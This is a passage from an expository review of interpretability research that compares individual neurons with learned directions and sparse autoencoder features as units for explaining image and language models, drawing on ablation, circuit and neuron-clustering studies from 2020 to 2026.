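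But the test needs more safeguards. A neuron is a special case of a direction, so a search through all directions should nearly always find one whose removal does at least as much damage as removing any single neuron. A fair comparison would choose the neuron and the direction on one set of pictures, test them on another, and remove a similar amount of activity for each. Even then, the test could understate the importance of either if the network holds copies of the same information elsewhere. The paper also says the test separates what is necessary from what is sufficient, but both parts of the test ablate a trained network, so they can't show what the network needed to learn.

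The paper suggests that class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring" for understanding networks and recommends studying properties that exist across neurons. The penalty experiments only partly support this recommendation. They show that networks can classify pictures with very unselective units, so the information must be in patterns across units. But showing that those patterns explain ordinary networks better would take the kind of head-to-head test that the paper recommends.

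### How far the findings moved the field

The selectivity experiments cannot have started the move from neurons to directions, because Szegedy and colleagues had already questioned the special status of neurons in 2013. *Net2Vec* and concept activation vectors appeared in 2018, the same year as Morcos and colleagues' ablation results. *Zoom In*, which proposed that features are directions, came out in March 2020, the same month as the first version of the penalty experiments.

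Work on directions in turn influenced some research on selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos cite *Net2Vec* as evidence that single-unit selectivity may be less important than researchers had thought. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* also gives *Net2Vec* as an example of how to study distributed representations, and praises concept activation vectors as an attempt to replace intuition with measurement.

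The reasons for the move were also different. Fong and Vedaldi worried about a shortage of units, and Olah and colleagues worried about units with several meanings. Both are problems for interpretation, and they would be just as serious if ablating selective neurons did enormous damage. Later comparisons also focused on interpretation. For example, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) tested whether directions in image networks are more interpretable than units, using an automatic measure of visual similarity that the researchers had checked against human judgements.

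Researchers who train sparse autoencoders want parts that each respond to one kind of thing, and they turned to directions because neurons were not selective enough. But Leavitt and Morcos questioned whether selectivity was the right thing to look for. Their penalty reduced class selectivity along other directions as well as along the units' axes, and ResNet18 became more accurate. If this counts against explaining a network by its class-selective neurons, it also counts against explaining it by class-selective directions, at least in the layers where selectivity declined along both.

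Leavitt and Morcos's findings fit better with the population view, which neuroscientists had already developed. Leavitt had previously found, in monkey recordings, that poorly selective neurons can improve decoding from a group of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos used that work to explain how unselective units could help a classifier. They also cited Raposo and colleagues and Saxena and Cunningham as signs that neuroscientists were already moving towards the population view.

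The clearest influence was on later research into selectivity itself. Ranadive and colleagues used the 2020 paper's penalty and tried to answer its closing question of why networks learn class selectivity if they don't need it.

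## Are neurons or learned features the better parts for explaining language models?

By 2025 researchers had found serious faults in sparse autoencoders, the standard method for finding meaningful directions in language models. That gave them a reason to look at neurons again, since studying neurons requires no second network and introduces no reconstruction error. The new work mostly measures how much neurons affect a model's predictions and how well a short description captures what they do. It almost never uses the class selectivity index, because a language model chooses from a huge vocabulary instead of a short list of classes.

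### What a neuron adds to the model

Each layer of a transformer adds twice to the residual stream, a running total kept for each position in the text. First an attention block adds information from other positions, then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each position separately and adds the result. The neurons discussed here are the hidden units of the MLP blocks. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta used in many of the experiments, has 14,336 of these neurons in each of its 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position in its residual stream.

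In recent models, each neuron calculates two weighted sums of the residual stream, a gate *g* and an input *u*, and combines them:

h = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU is a smooth version of the rectifier that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones nearly to zero. The neuron then adds *h* × *w* to the residual stream, where *h* is its activation and *w* is a list of 4,096 numbers that stays the same for every input. If *g* is 3 and *u* is 2, *h* is about 5.7. If *u* is −2 instead, *h* is about −5.7, and the neuron adds a vector of the same length in the opposite direction. Researchers therefore often study a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and call them its two poles.

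Researchers can describe a neuron by the inputs that activate it or by the vector it adds, and the two descriptions can give different impressions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the inputs would probably call this neuron polysemantic. An automated description of when it activates does not mention John.

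### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with autoencoder features on subject-verb agreement. Given "The athlete that the managers like", Llama 3.1 8B should score "does" higher than "do". They looked for small circuits that could produce this preference on their own, choosing the parts with 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence patterns and testing the circuits on 40 new pairs.

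To test a circuit, they fixed every unit outside it at its average activation and measured *m*, the margin by which the model preferred the right verb:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

Suppose the full model scores "does" 4 points above the alternative, the circuit alone scores it 3.8 points above, and the model with everything ablated scores the two equally. The circuit's faithfulness is then (3.8 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 0.95. Completeness uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model, so a perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to both scores, and about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's output. Circuits of autoencoder features had to be about as large to do as well.

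Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse than learned features, partly because researchers measured the MLP block's output, which sums the vectors from all its neurons, instead of the neurons' own activations. If only one neuron is active, its activation alone describes everything the block is doing. But that neuron changes nearly all 4,096 numbers in the output, and a circuit needs a great many of them to describe the same event. Circuits built from the activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the outputs. Arora and colleagues think this is because the nonlinearity gives the activations a privileged basis, which the outputs lack.

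A better way of choosing the neurons closed the remaining gap with the autoencoder. The usual method, integrated gradients, estimates a neuron's importance by moving its activation step by step between its values for two contrasting sentences, such as one with "athlete" and one with "athletes". At each step it measures how sensitive the answer is to a small change. This is slow, and the estimates can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP instead, which needs one backward pass through the model:

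importance = (change in the neuron's activation) × (sensitivity of the answer)

RelP calculates the sensitivity on a simplified model in which each nonlinear step acts as a fixed multiplier for that sentence. It also avoids counting products twice. If two numbers, 3 and 2, multiply to give 6, the ordinary calculation assigns 6 to each, for a total of 12. RelP halves this to 3 each, for a total of 6. The team used the simplified model only to choose neurons and tested the circuits on the real one.

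Arora and colleagues then traced how a version of Llama trained for conversation answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 important neurons, from which they picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Researchers at Anthropic had found similar groups in a different model using learned features. Suppressing the "Texas" group made Llama name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activity of a single "say a capital" neuron was enough to make Llama name the state instead of its capital.

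These results are good evidence that neurons can trace a computation with as few units as autoencoder features. They are weaker evidence that neurons are as easy to understand, because the researchers hand-picked fewer than a tenth of the 257 neurons, partly for their clear descriptions. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

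They also point to a 2025 paper by Gao and others, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which changes the model instead of the method used to explain it. In a weight-sparse network, most of the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections to explain. Neurons could be more useful units of explanation in such networks, but studying them can't show how readable an ordinary model's neurons are.

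### The "already clean" essay

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had been wrong to abandon neurons as the unit of explanation. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that made polysemantic neurons famous. The essay, which Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, claims that researchers misread the main early examples of superposition.

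One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to an MIT Technology Review report summarized by *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both. If so, people mistook a shape detector for a detector of two unrelated objects. Cat legs also activated the neuron, which the new interpretation still has to account for.

The other example is the circuit in *Zoom In* that spreads information about cars over neurons that mainly detect dogs. If the network were storing "car" in that combination, some later neuron would have to recover it, and Cammarata says none does. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit like it.

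The strongest evidence in the essay comes from retraining InceptionV1, whose last layer originally had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata trained new versions with ordinary improvements to the architecture, without adding neurons or changing the data, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. This should not have happened if the original neurons combined unrelated things because there were too few of them. Cammarata then varied the network's size by a factor of 300. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds, but these neurons did not combine unrelated things.

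This does test superposition, which predicts more mixing in a smaller network. But, as in the experiments that penalized selectivity, the retrained networks may have learned a different solution, so their clean neurons do not prove that the original network avoided superposition. Cammarata also retrained the original design, followed its least legible neurons through training, and found that they spread to related meanings instead of picking up arbitrary new ones.

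Cammarata calls this spreading "recursive generalization". One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated meanings. Recursive generalization explains how a neuron could acquire a strange mixture of meanings, but it doesn't make the mixture easy to predict. Some chain of associations connects almost any two things, so a chain proposed afterwards needs evidence from training, like the history of this neuron.

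From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a current language model, Cammarata roughly estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, even by its most lenient measure.

The two figures are far from comparable because the models and tools have changed and the new figure counts poles. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, about 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs may be unrelated. The estimate also depends on how weak an activation must be for a researcher to ignore it. For example, one neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. The estimate is also more optimistic than the results of Dravid and colleagues,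 who found that only neurons that recur across models tend to become more selective with scale.

Some researchers were not persuaded. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that over 99.99% of what happens inside a leading model is still not understood. Hilton's estimate could be right even if every neuron had a clear meaning, because a list of a million readable parts would not explain how they work together. Both researchers commented before the technical papers came out in November.

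### How many neurons a prediction needs

The first of those papers, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came from Cammarata's company and studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, the MLP blocks consist of many smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of them. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

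If the loss had been 2.0, it would have risen by 0.058, equivalent to the probability of the correct word falling from 0.50 to about 0.47. Most of the model's predictive ability therefore depends on a small share of activations. But the loss is an average over ordinary text, so it could hide serious damage to a rare ability, just as average accuracy hid the bed unit's effect on bedrooms.

Commercial interests are another reason to want an outside check. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the head of OpenAI took particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI was discussing buying or partnering with Goodfire.

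A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran the same kind of test on 23 open models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons still rose, because the total grew much faster than the share fell:

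| Family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

This result is largely compatible with Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons, because the two tasks differ in scope. Their circuit only has to choose between two forms of a verb, while the 286,000 neurons have to preserve the model's prediction over its whole vocabulary, whatever the text is about. Explaining one choice may take a few hundred neurons, but explaining everything the model does with a single word takes hundreds of thousands, and more in a more capable model.

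The group also found that the original figure of 7.8% excludes the Qwen model's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert's neurons too, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12%, which is still sparse and well below the 21.5% for the largest dense Gemma.

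Expert neurons may look selective partly because the router sends them only a few kinds of word. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens that the router sent them, but they looked almost as selective when the group sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead. The group has not run this check on the Qwen model, where the router's choice of expert depends much less on which token it is given.

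### Can a description predict a neuron?

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether neurons are readable. For each neuron, they looked at which earlier neurons drive it in each context and how later neurons use its output, then grouped the contexts where it had the same function into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

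AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways. A model that had read the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In the hardest test, the researchers ablated a neuron and substituted activations that the model had guessed token by token from the description. On text that activated the neuron strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that the test could repair.

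This last test is better than asking whether people find a description plausible, because it requires predicting the strength of each response and measures the effect on the model's predictions. Detection is easier because it only requires judging whether the neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. In 100,000 passages, the judge will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages will activate the neuron. The monarch butterfly unit in AlexNet had the same problem.

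High scores also need a baseline for comparison. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that common interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to an experiment in which a brain scanner and the standard statistics of the time seemed to find social emotions in a dead fish. To make a case for neurons in particular, researchers have to show that descriptions of random directions do worse. Tigges and colleagues included random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons do in circuits, but the headline figures of 95% and 73% describe only neurons. Those figures show that neurons are predictable, but not whether they are more predictable than other directions.

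Deciding what counts as one meaning is also difficult. The 2026 paper *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria that researchers use, such as responding to a coherent set of inputs, having a short description or playing a single causal role. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. Tigges and colleagues group contexts mainly by causal role and only secondarily by how similar the texts are. By that standard, the John neuron could have a single mode, even though a sparse autoencoder with separate features for the Gospel and the password cracker would describe the neuron's inputs better.

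The descriptions may also be least reliable in unexpected situations, where people most need them. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one original purpose of this research was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in such situations. Researchers base a neuron's description on the text they happened to test, and the neuron's rare second mode might matter only in a situation that none of that text covers.

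### Three old objections to neurons

Two researchers at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap, re-examined researchers' reasons for abandoning neurons. Besides having several meanings, neurons seemed to use a different code in each layer, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens to interpret the vectors that neurons add to the residual stream, and tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their output to other layers.

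They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. This is relevant to superposition because a neuron's vector never changes. If a neuron helped to represent both cats and cars, it would add something about cars whenever it fired for a cat, and other neurons would have to cancel it. Such double meanings seem to be rare, at least as far as the J-lens can detect them. The finding is consistent with the older observation that one neuron fires for unrelated inputs, since the John neuron does that while adding only one word.

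Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers can compare neurons from different depths. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. This is a distributed code that people can still read, as in the earlier example of a network that represents a green triangle with one neuron for green and another for triangles. Such a code lets a model store more facts than it has neurons, even without superposition.

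*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests whether neurons are useful in practice. The researchers chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, without training or labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training.

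Sparse autoencoders had a similar record against trained classifiers in the studies described earlier, and training them takes a lot of compute, so this comparison gives neurons a practical advantage. Steering is weaker evidence of whether a neuron has a clear meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt trained the vector to do this, and a typical neuron may behave more simply. Still, a neuron or learned direction that reliably produces one behaviour at one strength could do something else at another.

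### Six neurons for the word after "an"

All these studies start from a single neuron or a task that the researchers chose. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for groups of neurons without deciding in advance what the groups should do. The team, most of them at Goodfire, used Llama 3.1 8B and the following procedure:

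1. For each of 10 million prompts, find the five neurons in each layer that most affect the predicted next token, by multiplying each neuron's activation by the prediction's sensitivity to it.
2. Link two neurons if they appear together on these lists much more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
3. Use a clustering algorithm to divide the linked neurons into groups, at six levels of coarseness, and keep groups of up to 128 neurons.
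4. On 10 million new prompts, test whether removing a group changes the prediction, and whether the prediction survives if the group stays and the other neurons in its layers go.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions measures the change. If the model was certain of a word and now gives it probability *q*, the divergence is −ln *q*. A divergence of 0.05 then means that the word's probability fell from 100% to about 95%, and 0.7 means that it fell to about 50%.

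One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing these neurons on 8,000 prompts that ended in "an" gave a median divergence of 4.99. Removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. The team then removed all but ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, keeping the six and four others that rank among the most important in their layers for more than 20% of prompts. The median divergence was 0.053, so the predictions hardly changed.

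Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 combinations of keeping or removing the six neurons on 100 prompts. They still kept the same four widely used neurons and ablated the rest of those layers. The last column shows what the divergence would mean for a word the model had been certain of.

| Neurons kept from the group | Average divergence | Probability left |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 | 94% |
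| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 | 93% to 94% |
| All but those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 | 52% |
| All but those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 | 11% |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 | 93% |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 | 82% |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 | 51% |
| None | 4.56 | 1% |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest by itself, but the model loses almost nothing without it if the other five remain. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, in which the neurons contribute unequally to the same result and several combinations of them are enough to produce it. A researcher who ablated one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that none of the six matters. Copies of a unit can cause the same mistake in image classifiers.

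Other groups work differently, such as one with seven neurons that copies names from earlier in a text. When a prompt mentions malware disguised as "Delta.exe" and then reaches "should check the", the model continues with "Delta", but without the group it continues with "location". Removing just one neuron from this group raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. So a small group may or may not contain an indispensable neuron, and only ablating combinations of neurons shows whether it does.

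The "an" result supports treating neurons as parts, since six of them account for a common behaviour. It gives less support to the single neuron as the unit, because the natural part here is a small population whose members each have a describable role. Neither side of the older debate over grandmother cells spent much time on this middle position.

### How much of the model the groups explain

Shilov and colleagues found thousands of groups of neurons. On 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one group passed their tests. To see how many would pass by chance, they shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, which preserves the groups' sizes and how often each neuron appears. In a smaller run, at least one shuffled group passed on 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real groups. The real groups do much better than chance, although nearly a third of their coverage could come from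 including important neurons, however they are grouped.

A group that passes the tests accounts for what the MLP neurons contribute in at least one layer, at the last position of the prompt. It does not necessarily explain the whole prediction, which also depends on attention and on the other layers. Coverage falls to 8.7% if a group must account for at least four layers and to 3.3% for at least twelve.

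Most of the groups do fairly simple things. When a language model sorted them by function, 42% completed common phrases such as "each other", and about 20% suppressed a particular word, such as "fraction". Only 3.7% retrieved information or computed something. Grammar groups made up only 2.9% but covered 15.3% of the explained prompts, because grammar matters in every kind of text. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

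The other 90% of prompts are not evidence against neurons. The method misses groups that work across several positions, and at each level of coarseness a neuron can belong to only one group. A prompt also cannot count toward the 10% if removing the relevant layers hardly changes the prediction, because a group then has little to explain. But nobody yet knows whether most of the other prompts depend on small groups that the method missed or on patterns over thousands of neurons, so the result is hard to reconcile with a confident claim that the whole network is clean.

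The groups of neurons that do arithmetic suggest how an explanation can combine neurons and directions. Shilov and colleagues describe work by Feucht and others, who found 28 neurons in one layer of the same model that perform base-10 addition. The model reuses them for questions about hours, months and days of the week. The neurons fall into sets that track cycles of different lengths, and these cycles resemble the circles of weekdays and months that other researchers found in activation space. Explaining such a calculation may require both the circle, to describe what the model represents, and the neurons, to identify which parts compute it.

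### Superposition in the residual stream

Even if neurons are fairly clean, the features that autoencoders find may come from superposition elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026) suggests in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a typical well-trained transformer uses something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons.

Saving space matters much more in the residual stream than in the neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, 458,752 neurons add vectors to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, or 112 neurons for every dimension. These vectors can't all be at right angles, so some must overlap. The neurons have no such bottleneck. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise from interference, and that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. A method that splits a model's weights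 into separate components found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons, whereas we would expect more under superposition.

These arguments make superposition among neurons seem unnecessary and inefficient, but they don't rule it out. Neurons with several meanings don't prove that it occurs, either. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that features may lie at right angles to each other without lining up with the neurons.

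The proposal fits several results that otherwise seem to conflict. Circuits were 100 times smaller when Arora and colleagues measured the neurons before their vectors entered the residual stream. De Varda and colleagues found that the residual stream's own axes are only slightly better than random ones. A single neuron's vector can also have a clear meaning even though the residual stream, which holds only the sum of thousands of such vectors, has no readable axis.

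On this account, researchers would use neurons to explain what an MLP block computes and learned directions to explain what the residual stream contains. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects a similar division. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable, and predicts that the residual stream will need a tool that finds whole subspaces. For attention, he expects researchers to break down the weights themselves, so neither neurons nor a dictionary of single directions would be enough.
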